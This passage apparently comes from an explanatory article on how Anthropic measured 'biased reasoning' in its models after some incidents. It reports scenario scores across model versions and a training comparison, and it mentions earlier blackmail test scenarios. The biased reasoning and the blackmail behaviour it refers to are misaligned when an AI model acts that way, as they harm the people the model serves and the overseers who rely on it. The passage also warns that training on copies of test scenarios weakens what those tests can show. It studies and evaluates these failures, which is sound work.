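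Some evidence suggests that training helped. Anthropic ran its models five times through each of 12 simulated scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning and graded the answers from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged under 2. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so the newer models apparently improved on a failure that nobody was specifically measuring. This is probably the best sign so far that good behavior can carry over to unlisted failures.

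A more controlled comparison also favors training. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, which averaged about 5.2, and continued its training with more tasks that teach appropriate limits. Its average fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic released. However, the researchers had built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which may exaggerate how much better the alternatives are.

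Anthropic has made its simulations of the incidents a standard part of testing before release, so it should be able to catch the same behavior next time. But the failure is now a listed one. If Anthropic trains future models on close copies of these simulations, as it once did with the blackmail scenarios, a score of 0% on them will be much weaker evidence than it would be today.
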